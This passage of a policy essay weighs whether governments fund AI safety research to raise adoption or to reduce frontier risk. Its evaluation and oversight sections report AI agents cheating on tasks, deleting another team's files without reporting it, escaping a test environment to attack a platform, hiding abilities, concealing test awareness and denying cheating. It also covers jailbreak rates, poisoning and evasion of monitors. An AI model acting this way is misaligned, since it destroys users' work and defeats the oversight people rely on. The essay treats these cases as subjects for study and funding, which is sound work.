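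On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with deepfakes as a major focus (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). The paper was still not out on 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). Advanced models had thus begun to affect India's plans for regulation, but its list of funded safety projects had not changed since the previous autumn.

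## Whether safety research increases adoption

Canada, India and Singapore justify their safety spending mainly by saying that it will get more people to use AI, and British and American officials say the same about some of theirs. This is really five claims, and the argument needs all of them:

1. Research makes AI systems safer.
2. People can tell that the systems are safer.
3. They trust the systems more as a result.
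4. People who trust AI more use it more.
5. The extra use is worth having.

The evidence that safety research increases adoption is weak for the average firm, because most firms that don't use AI can't see what they would use it for. The argument is much stronger for hospitals, armed forces and other places where somebody has to prove that a system is reliable before anyone may use it.

### Safety that customers can't see

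Safety research can improve products, but customers often don't hear about it. For example, the US federal centre reports flaws to developers in confidence, and developers can fix them without giving anyone a new reason to trust the model.

Many people don't know when they are using AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 90% of the people surveyed used social media, but nearly half didn't know that it relies on AI. People who don't know that a product contains AI are unlikely to notice that the AI has improved.

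Governments can get around this problem by arguing, as India's IT ministry does, that people notice accidents even if they don't notice safety.

Everyday harms don't seem to have stopped many people from using AI so far. Two in five people in the same survey had experienced or seen bad results from AI, such as lost privacy or inaccurate output, yet two in three used it regularly. A disaster might reduce use more, partly because governments could cut off access, as American officials did with Claude Fable 5. Surveys of today's customers can't measure the value of preventing such a disaster.

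### The trust study behind Canada's strategy

Canada's strategy takes its evidence about trust from this survey. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada noted that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for training and literacy. The University of Melbourne ran the study independently, with some funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, including at least 1,000 in each country. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, either by relying on its output or by giving it information. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care, or AI in hiring and promotion. They also asked how often people intentionally used AI tools, and counted anyone who used them at least every few months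 as a regular user.

46% of respondents were willing to trust the kind of AI they were asked about, but 66% used AI regularly. So at least a fifth of the sample used AI regularly without being willing to trust the kind in the question.

People who trusted AI more tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.23, so differences in trust statistically account for roughly a quarter of the variation in use.

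This doesn't show that trust causes use, and Gillespie and colleagues warn against reading their correlations that way. Use could instead cause trust, since people who have found a chatbot helpful for months will probably come to trust it. Or something else, such as age, could affect both. More than 80% of people under 35 used AI regularly, compared with less than half of those aged 55 and over, and younger people were also more trusting.

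A made-up example shows how age alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that among 100 young people, 80 use AI and 60 trust it, while among 100 older people, 40 use it and 30 trust it. If trust makes no difference to use within each group, then 48 of the 60 young people who trust AI use it, as do 12 of the 30 older people who trust it. Across both groups, 67% of the people who trust AI use it, compared with 55% of the rest. A minister who saw only the combined figures might pay for a campaign to raise trust, which would not increase use.

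The study also includes a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor combined confidence in institutions with a belief that current laws are adequate, and had a coefficient of 0.62. The coefficient was 0.23 for expected benefits and only −0.08 for worry about risks. If these figures reflect causes, good laws and respected institutions would increase trust more than research that reduces people's worries about particular risks. But the model has the same problem with causation, because trusting people may assume that the laws are adequate. It also predicts whether people accept AI in society, not whether they use it.

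### Countries with high use and low trust

The table uses the same survey and an earlier one that the Melbourne team ran in 17 countries in late 2022. It covers the six countries whose programmes appear above, plus Finland and Hungary. Trust and willingness to rely on AI are average scores out of seven.

| Country | Trust, 2024 | Regular users, 2024 | Willingness to rely on AI, 2022 → 2024 | Employees using AI at work, 2022 → 2024 |
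|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.2 | 92% | 5.4 → 5.2 | 89% → 96% |
| Singapore | 4.3 | 73% | 4.4 → 4.3 | 67% → 77% |
| Hungary | 4.1 | 50% | – | – |
| Britain | 3.9 | 52% | 4.1 → 3.7 | 37% → 60% |
| United States | 3.8 | 53% | 4.2 → 3.9 | 37% → 66% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 50% | 4.0 → 3.6 | 34% → 58% |
| Australia | 3.6 | 50% | 3.9 → 3.5 | 36% → 59% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 55% | 3.4 → 3.4 | 56% → 57% |

Finns trusted AI least of all 47 nationalities, but more of them used it regularly than Americans, Britons or Canadians did. Hungarians trusted AI much more than Finns did but used it less. According to official EU figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), 37.8% of Finnish firms used AI, a share second only to Denmark's and nearly twice the EU average.

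National averages can mislead, since the Finns who use AI may be the minority who trust it. The changes over time are harder to explain this way. In all six countries with programmes, people became less willing to rely on AI while more employees used it at work. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and a useful product seems to have affected adoption far more than the fall in trust did. Use might have grown faster if trust had held up, but a government can't say that low trust stopped Canadians from adopting AI while their use of it at work rose by 24 percentage points.

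### Why firms say they don't use AI

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that 78.1% of businesses with no plans to use AI in the coming year called it irrelevant to the goods or services they provide. Only 8.1% mentioned privacy or security, and 3.2% mentioned bias. Some businesses that called AI irrelevant might still benefit from it, as a roofer might by using it for invoices, but making AI safer won't persuade a firm to adopt it if the firm has no use for it.

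Other surveys seem to contradict this. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis of EU data by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's AI council, found that 70% of these firms lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, and 53% worried about data protection. Only 18% thought AI wouldn't be useful. Among British small firms with no plans to use AI, YouGov found that 49% were concerned about privacy and security, while 30% saw no value in it. But Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) is closer to the Canadian result. Most people who hadn't used generative AI said the main reason was that they didn't need it.

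| Survey | Who answered | AI not relevant, useful or needed | Privacy, data protection or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada, 2025 | Firms with no plans to use AI | 78% | 8% |
| EU data, 2025 | Firms that considered AI but don't use it | 18% | 53% |
| YouGov | British small firms with no plans to use AI | 30% | 49% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | People who hadn't used generative AI (main reason only) | 64% | 7% |

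Much of the disagreement comes from who answered. The EU statisticians put the question only to firms that had considered using AI and didn't use it, and these were 11% of all firms in the survey. A firm has to think of a use for AI before it starts worrying about the risks of that use, so firms that never got that far are missing. As a share of *all* firms, those held back by data protection come to about 6%:

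52.7% × 11.1% ≈ 5.9%

In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) noted that only about 2% of medium-sized companies had called AI useless and concluded that most understood its potential. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because most companies were never asked. The YouGov result is harder to reconcile with the Canadian one, because both surveys covered firms with no plans to use AI. Small differences in the answer options can change results like these a lot.

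The British government's research is mostly consistent with Canada's. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* is based on interviews with 3,500 firms in early 2025, 51% of which didn't see AI as relevant to them. The most common barriers were having no identified need (71%) and limited skills (60%), according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the survey. Ethical concerns were less common, but 80% of the firms that had them considered them a significant barrier. Firms that didn't use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they didn't understand how it would work in their business. Most firms said that their concerns about trust hadn't prevented or delayed their deployment of AI.

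More recent figures from the Office for National Statistics show that about 35% of British firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. Some 41% reported no barriers, and the rest most often mentioned expertise or cost. OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* found that few small and medium-sized firms view generative AI negatively. The most common barrier they reported was that it doesn't suit their work.

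Trust still matters to some extent. Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026), a study of a group of digitally advanced European countries, lists doubts about accuracy and reliability among the barriers to adoption, and cybersecurity and privacy among the barriers firms mention most.

The newest Canadian figures allow a rough upper limit on how much safety research could do. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses used AI and 13.4% said cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited their use. Suppose that nobody in the second group used AI yet, and that research persuaded every one of them to start:

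19.2% + 13.4% = 32.6%

That is little more than half of Canada's 60% target. The real effect would be smaller, since some of the worried firms already use AI and others have additional reasons not to use it. But the sum leaves out firms that worry about wrong answers, and firms that call AI irrelevant partly because they don't believe it works. AI use had already risen by seven percentage points in a year before ministers published the strategy, so much of the growth will probably happen without help from safety research.

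### Experiments with labels and explanations

In the Melbourne survey, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if safeguards such as monitoring and human oversight were in place. Checks by an independent third party, which British ministers want to turn into an industry, had the lowest support of the eight safeguards, at 74%. But it is easy to agree that a safeguard sounds reassuring, and people aren't always good at predicting what would change their behaviour, so experiments are a better test.

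The results for labels are mixed. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased their trust and stated willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who already trusted the organisation behind the seal. If that's right, a certificate from an unknown organisation will do little to increase trust, however rigorous the tests.

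Both a model's stated accuracy and people's experience with it affect how much they rely on it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach had people make predictions, see what a model predicted, and then decide whether to change their answers. The model's stated accuracy influenced how often people switched to its answer. The performance they then observed also mattered, and could alter the effect of the stated figure. This is encouraging for honest testing, because a good score won't keep customers relying on a bad product for long if they can see its mistakes.

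More worryingly, explanations can lead people to accept bad advice from AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on three kinds of task, sometimes with an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve the results that people and AI achieved together. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model reached its figures didn't follow its predictions more closely than the others did, and they were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

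These were short studies of ordinary people, and a hospital's purchasing committee might behave differently. There is some experimental evidence on firms, but it concerns competition. *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes a randomised trial within a survey of euro-area firms, in which firms planned to invest more in AI after learning about their competitors' investment. Many of the AI users DSIT interviewed also said they had adopted AI to stay competitive.

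### Trust that a system deserves

The explanation experiments show why a government shouldn't simply try to raise trust. Trust is warranted when a system's performance justifies it, and over-reliance is trusting the system more than its performance justifies, for example by accepting answers that a quick check would have shown to be wrong.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to summarise claims. Each correct summary saves £10 of staff time, and each wrong one costs £50 to put right. If a proportion *p* of the summaries are correct, the average value of a summary is:

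£10 × p − £50 × (1 − p)

The insurer breaks even when about 83% of the summaries are correct. At 80% it loses £2 a summary, and at 90% it gains £4. Research that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% therefore makes the tool worth using. A reassuring label may also bring in customers, but if accuracy stays at 80%, they will lose money.

Over-reliance is already common. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. But when DSIT asked the people responsible for technology in firms that use AI, 84% said that somebody checked or contributed to the AI's output. Both findings could be true, since staff may skip checks that their firm requires.

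Three-quarters of the British firms using AI said it had improved productivity, though 77% had seen no change in revenue. These are the firms' own estimates from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. They may not show whether extra use is worthwhile, because these firms adopted AI without waiting for more safety research. Firms that need persuading may have less to gain, or may have good reason to be careful. The figures also exclude harm to outsiders, such as job applicants rejected by a biased tool.

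### When proof is a condition of use

A defender of the adoption rationale can fairly object that the average firm is the wrong test. A hairdresser can simply start using a chatbot, but a hospital can't let software read cancer scans just because a doctor likes it, and an air force can't put an untested program in charge of a missile. In these fields, someone with authority must first see proof that the system is reliable. The public doesn't have to notice that the system is safer, because a few experts examine the evidence and decide.

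Research can increase use even if it doesn't change the product. Suppose a regulator will approve a scan-reading program only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of tumours it misses is entirely below 5%. In a trial with 300 tumours, the program misses nine, or 3%, but the interval extends to about 5.6%, so the regulator rejects the program. A larger trial with 1,200 tumours finds the same 3% rate, but the interval now extends only to about 4.1%, so the regulator approves it. The second trial lets hospitals use the program and gives them good reason to trust it.

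The Canadian figures fit this argument. Statistics Canada found that cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited the use of AI in 26.4% of health care businesses, about twice the national rate, and in 30% of businesses with at least 100 employees. Regulatory concerns were also unusually common in health care. Large organisations and hospitals are a small share of all businesses but employ and treat many people, so a survey that counts every firm equally will understate how much safety research could increase adoption.

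This reply is convincing for defence and medicine, but it doesn't support the rationale as a whole. Approval removes only one obstacle to adoption, and DARPA hasn't yet shown that AI Forge's research leads agencies to deploy anything. Suppliers also have a strong commercial reason to pay for trials they must complete before they can sell, so public money makes the most difference when it pays for something many suppliers can use, such as a shared set of scans.

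The reply also applies only to research that produces proof someone is asking for, which most alignment theory doesn't. If a government required developers to show, before releasing a frontier model, that people could keep it under control, alignment and control research would become a condition of adoption too. The American early-access scheme is the closest to such a rule in the six countries, but it is officially voluntary and covers only hacking.

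## Which interpretability, evaluation and robustness projects each reason favours

Safety research is most likely to increase adoption where someone demands proof that a system is reliable. A government that mainly wants more people to use AI should therefore fund work that produces such proof. One that mainly fears severe harm should fund work on what the most capable models could do, or might try to do. The programmes in the six countries fit this pattern only loosely.

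| Programme | Main reason given | Amount | Systems studied | Research areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Alignment Project | Reducing risk | £27 million, partly private | Frontier models and more capable future systems | Alignment, AI control, interpretability, evaluation |
| Britain: Safeguarded AI | Reducing risk, now also security | £59 million | AI that runs or checks critical systems | Mathematical proofs of safety |
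| Britain: Challenge Fund | Both | £5 million | Frontier models; AI in finance, health care and energy | Robustness, safeguards against misuse, human oversight |
| Britain: Centre for AI Measurement | Increasing adoption | £10.5 million | Commercial products and highly capable systems | Evaluation, assurance |
| US: AI Forge | Increasing adoption, mainly in defence | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | AI for military and intelligence work | Interpretability, AI control, robustness |
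| US: federal testing centre | Security, with some adoption | Unclear | American and Chinese frontier models, AI agents | Evaluation, robustness |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Increasing adoption | C$100 million from two announcements | Chatbots, agents and future systems | Alignment, misinformation, bias, AI control, evaluation |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Keeping people safe | A$29.9 million | Future systems, through the Alignment Project | Evaluation, alignment |
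| India: Safe and Trusted AI | Increasing adoption | ₹20.46 crore (under £2 million) | Mostly specific applications | Bias, privacy, deepfake detection, auditing |
| Singapore: testing pilot and Digital Trust Centre | Increasing adoption | S$50 million for the centre | Mostly generative AI products in use | Evaluation, assurance |

The systems a programme studies are the better guide to why a government funds it. Programmes with a risk rationale tend to study frontier models or systems that nobody has built yet, while programmes with an adoption rationale tend to study something a customer already has or wants. The research area is a poor guide, because evaluation appears in most rows and AI control is a large part of a Pentagon programme to get AI into use.

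The table's ten rows come from only six countries and aren't independent. Canada and Australia both support the Alignment Project, whose 60 projects come from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Much of the alignment research in the table therefore goes back to one British decision that other governments supported.

The second column also does not show mixed motives. Britain launched the Alignment Project a week after the White House had called for similar research, as Transformer noted. Ministers gave both reasons for funding the project.

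Differences in research capacity are harder to allow for. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. If India divided its whole five-year safety allocation among 100 researchers, each would get less than £20,000. Britain might therefore do more frontier research than India even if both governments funded it for the same reason. A better test would be to follow one institution as its reason for funding changed. This is roughly what happened at the US testing centre, where much of the testing continued.

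### Interpretability: explaining a decision or finding a hidden aim

Some buyers can't legally use a system they can't explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, because nobody can put firm limits on its errors. Anthropic sells AI, so Amodei has an interest in its adoption, but he is also in a good position to know why customers turn it down. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, makes a similar argument to his about government agencies.

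Interpretability research for these buyers has to produce methods that explain a particular decision to a particular person. A mortgage officer must be able to tell an applicant which facts affected the decision, but doesn't need a general theory of the model. DARPA likewise wants explanations tailored to different users, and wants researchers to measure how well those explanations work on tasks from real missions.

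Researchers who are looking for hidden aims may have no suspicious decision to explain, because the model's answers may all look fine. One tool for this job comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first takes a snapshot of that model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in ordinary language. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training reduces the error:

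error = distance between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones

If the description leaves out something important, the second model can't reconstruct it, so training pushes the first model to put more of the information into words. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its answers didn't reveal this.

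The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the two copies could in principle come to use a phrase in a way that misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. This is reasonable in an investigation, where a description is a lead to follow up, but a bank couldn't reasonably give a rejected applicant an unverified description as the explanation for its decision.

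Both reasons favour interpretability tools that help explain a failure after it has happened. DARPA wants tools that can suggest testable explanations when an agent departs from its instructions, perhaps by tracing the behaviour to a particular stage of training. An air force would want such a tool after a failed mission, and AISI had a similar need after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Reducing risk is the main reason to look for hidden aims in a model that has shown no problems, because few customers will pay to investigate a product that seems to work.

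### Evaluation: certifying a product or measuring a danger

A company that submits a product for certification hopes for a high score, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities indicates risk. The tester also has to worry about underestimating the model. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes how an AI system might strategically withhold its abilities during training to avoid unwanted changes.

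People who test for dangerous abilities try to draw out a model's best performance. They may give it extra tools, better instructions and many attempts, since a criminal could do the same. A certifier, however, should test the product as customers will use it. If the certifier gave a hospital's note-taking program 20 attempts at each summary and kept the best, the result would be useless to a doctor who gets only one attempt.

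CNAS argued that the federal government is well placed to evaluate highly capable systems because it is neutral, can sustain projects for years and has access to classified information. That access matters mostly for evaluating dangerous abilities, because a private auditor can find out what a good hiring decision looks like but may not be allowed to know which details would help somebody build a weapon.

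Cheating by AI agents, which the US centre also studies, matters to both customers and risk researchers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in early December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 settings and that testers repeat every variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

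OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business choosing an agent would want these figures to avoid losing its files. Yet Gray Swan classes the benchmark under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks, rather than under any of its five general risks, such as bias and data protection.

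The classification makes sense if an agent that breaks small rules is more likely to break important ones. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic reported in August that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they weren't supposed to use.

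AISI, whose main job is reducing risk, had also measured cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A manager who relies on an agent's own account of its work has as much reason to worry about this as a security official does.

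Small differences in the Gray Swan results give buyers little reason to prefer one model over another. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be nearly as high as the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits commercially from demand for testing and from the goodwill of the companies it ranks.

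Research on reducing cheating also fits both reasons. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then removed those parameters after training. This could prevent even some cheating that the monitors had missed, though so far only in small models with simple monitors. If it works in large models, customers will get more reliable agents and risk researchers will have one less route to dangerous behaviour to worry about.

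### Robustness: protecting the user or protecting everyone else

Robustness research includes both stopping attackers from hijacking an AI assistant with hidden instructions and stopping users from jailbreaking a chatbot to get help with a chemical weapon. Customers have a much stronger reason to pay for protection against hijacking, because the victim is usually the assistant's user, while the victims of a chemical weapon would be strangers.

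A model can be good at resisting one kind of attack and poor at resisting another. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A government that funded only protection for users couldn't assume that safeguards against weapons research would improve too.

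The two uses also require different standards. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

After 50 attempts, this gives about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating an idea that can't work. But the calculation shows why a failure rate that a shop could accept in a customer-service chatbot would be alarming in a safeguard against weapons. It also shows why it helps to identify and block people who keep trying, since a safeguard is much more likely to hold against three attempts than against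 50.

Some robustness research helps both to increase adoption and to reduce risk. DARPA warns that even a small, fixed number of manipulated files can create a hidden weakness in a model trained on data from the internet. An attacker could use it to make a company's software fail or to switch off a safeguard. DARPA also worries about attackers who use AI to make thousands of attempts a second, and wants defences that make such attacks harder.

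### Overseeing systems abler than their overseers

Research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, appears mainly under the risk rationale. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* defines scalable oversight as assessing AI on tasks where people lack the expertise, money or time to judge the result. One proposed method is debate, which is included in the Alignment Project's research agenda.

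An ordinary guarantee of accuracy may not be enough. Standard theory treats the remaining errors as random, but the alignment team at UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur. In a hypothetical case, a model writes a million lines of code, and its supervisors can guarantee that 99.9% of them are safe. Most of the other 1,000 lines may do little damage if they are scattered at random, but a model that can choose where they go could put them all in the part of the program that keeps intruders out.

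The team therefore funds theory on how to strengthen such guarantees, and expects to combine these guarantees with other evidence. This work has few obvious customers today, because a business that wants an AI system to answer routine emails already has plenty of people who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

There is at least one exception. In its challenge on scientific discovery, DARPA asks for better scalable oversight, including automated judges and ways to check their reliability, so that scientists can build on the results. If more buyers use AI for work they can't check themselves, oversight research will become more relevant to adoption. CNAS also recommends research that anticipates rapid progress, because such research will matter most if AI turns out to be transformative.

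Both reasons favour monitoring AI systems while they work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that people need to detect ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, and mentions financial services and critical infrastructure among the places where agents may work. The same monitor could alert a bank to a mistaken payment and a developer to an agent trying to avoid supervision.

### An invented budget

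An invented example shows how much the choice of reason can matter, and how much of the difference disappears when officials ask what firms would fund anyway. Six projects cost the same, and a government can afford four. Experts have scored each project out of ten for adoption and for reducing risk, and estimated the share of the work that private firms would fund without government help. The additional value is the part that public money adds:

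additional value = value × (1 − share that firms would fund anyway)

| Project | Adoption value | Risk value | Share firms would fund | Additional adoption value | Additional risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator explanations | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Detecting deception | 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Product certification | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
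| Adversarial robustness | 7 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Oversight theory | 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

An official who ranks the projects by adoption value will fund certification, operator explanations, robustness and dangerous-capability tests, which have a combined risk value of 17. An official who ranks them by risk value will fund deception detection, dangerous-capability tests, oversight theory and robustness, which have a combined risk value of 30. Both will fund robustness and dangerous-capability tests.

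If the first official ranks the projects by *additional* adoption value, detecting deception replaces certification. The total risk value rises from 17 to 25, although the official still cares only about adoption. Three of the four projects are now also on the risk official's list. That list stays the same when the risk official also allows for private funding.

The two reasons favour more similar projects when only the value added by a grant is counted, because firms tend to pay for research that helps them sell products. In the example, certification has the highest adoption value, but firms would fund nine-tenths of it anyway, so a grant adds little. Detecting deception has a third of certification's adoption value, but a grant for it adds more than twice as much.

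With these figures, the adoption official's first list, made up of the four projects with the highest adoption scores, is also a poor way to increase adoption. It adds 8.4 points of adoption value that firms wouldn't have paid for, less than the revised list (9.6) or even the risk official's list (8.9).

This result depends on firms spending most on the projects with the highest adoption value. If they would fund the same share of every project, the adjustment wouldn't change either ranking. The result also depends on the estimates for particular projects. For example, if firms would fund more than 70% of the work on detecting deception, its additional adoption value would fall below 0.9 and it would drop off the adoption official's revised list.

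In practice, officials would struggle to estimate these shares. Applicants' assurances, which AISI's Challenge Fund asks for, are weak evidence. Officials could learn more by checking what companies are already doing, and by following up rejected applications to see which projects went ahead with other funding.

### What firms already pay for

The share that firms would fund can change quickly. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team had mainly aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

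A nearer payoff here means earlier help with safety, not necessarily more sales. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needed to investigate recent incidents, including the one in AISI's test. It already uses interpretability tools in its product monitors, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

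Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving particular problems and measuring the results. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that it has built detectors that look for signs of cheating inside a model.

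These changes strengthen the case for public funding of long-term interpretability research and weaken it somewhat for monitors that developers are already building. A government concerned with risk might still want better monitors, but it should ask which ones the companies would build without its help. The long-term work still has some private funding, since Anthropic's team will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

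The same goes for safeguards against misuse. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. It compared the system with the results of its bug bounties for outside researchers, looking at its safeguards against biological weapons between April and September 2026. The company set this goal for itself, so a grant for the same work might have done little more than save it money.

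But private research can't fully replace public research if nobody outside the company can use it. A monitor that Anthropic runs on Claude doesn't protect people who use another company's model. CNAS's priorities for federal funding include work that companies have little incentive to do or to publish. Anthropic did release the code for its tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, along with versions for popular open models, so other researchers can build on it. When a company keeps its work secret, a government could reasonably pay for a public version.

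One aim of DARPA's AI Forge is to reduce the technical risk of difficult research enough for frontier companies to invest in it. If that works, companies will be willing to fund a larger share of this research themselves, and public money will add less to the same projects than it did at the start. DARPA revises the research challenges every six months and could use those revisions to drop the ones that companies have taken up.

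## What the choice of reason means for frontier risk

A government that funds safety research to increase adoption may also reduce frontier risk, the risk of very large harm from the most capable models. In the invented budget above, the two officials agreed on three of their four projects once they took private funding into account. But the reason for funding matters a lot when most of the harm would fall on strangers, or when the dangerous model has no customers.

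Of the four main arguments about this, one favours the adoption rationale and three count against it.

### Larger and steadier budgets

The argument for presenting safety research as a way to help the economy assumes that ministers of every party want economic growth, while only some worry about AI catastrophes. If so, officials who present it this way will get more money for the research and keep that money after an election. The argument also assumes that enough of the money reaches research on frontier models to make those models less dangerous.

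Advocates of safety research seem to believe the first two premises. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI research plan in April 2025, CNAS argued for interpretability research partly on the grounds that it would help the public sector adopt AI. This argument was probably more persuasive to the administration than a warning about extinction would have been, since the administration removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing centre that June.

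Changes of government give the argument mixed support. The best case for it is the United States, where the Trump administration hasn't repeated its predecessor's warning about existential risk but has kept the testing centre and set up AI Forge. Many people who worry about existential risk also want AI Forge's research. However, the administration proposed deep cuts to the National Science Foundation, and it's unclear whether the testing centre gained or lost money.

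Britain's experience counts against the argument. A Conservative government set up AISI mainly because of the risks, and Labour, which took office in July 2024, pledged it larger sums. The two governments' pledges may cover different numbers of years, but a programme with a risk rationale clearly survived a change of party. Labour ministers also said the institute would help growth, so it's hard to know how much each reason contributed to their support.

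Safety's share of Canada's whole AI package was roughly 2% under Justin Trudeau, whose ministers stressed threats such as disinformation. It stayed there under Mark Carney, who is from the same party but whose ministers stressed adoption. India has relied on the adoption rationale throughout, and safety gets a far smaller share of its AI budget than in Canada.

The adoption rationale can therefore help this research survive under a government that dislikes talk of catastrophe, but there is little sign that it leads to bigger budgets. Even a bigger budget might pay for less work on frontier risk. For example, a £100 million safety programme meant to increase adoption would provide £10 million for work on frontier models if it spent 10% on them, while a £40 million programme that spent 80% on them would provide £32 million.

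### Harms that buyers don't bear

The second argument is that the adoption rationale leaves gaps. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to pay for research that would reduce them. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image usually isn't a customer of the company whose model produced it. The argument runs as follows:

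1. A government that wants more adoption will fund the safety research that buyers want.
2. Buyers mainly want protection from harm that they would suffer themselves.
3. Other people would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe.
4. The government will therefore spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

A simple formula shows how large the gap can be:

value to the buyer = buyer's share of the harm × reduction in probability × size of the harm

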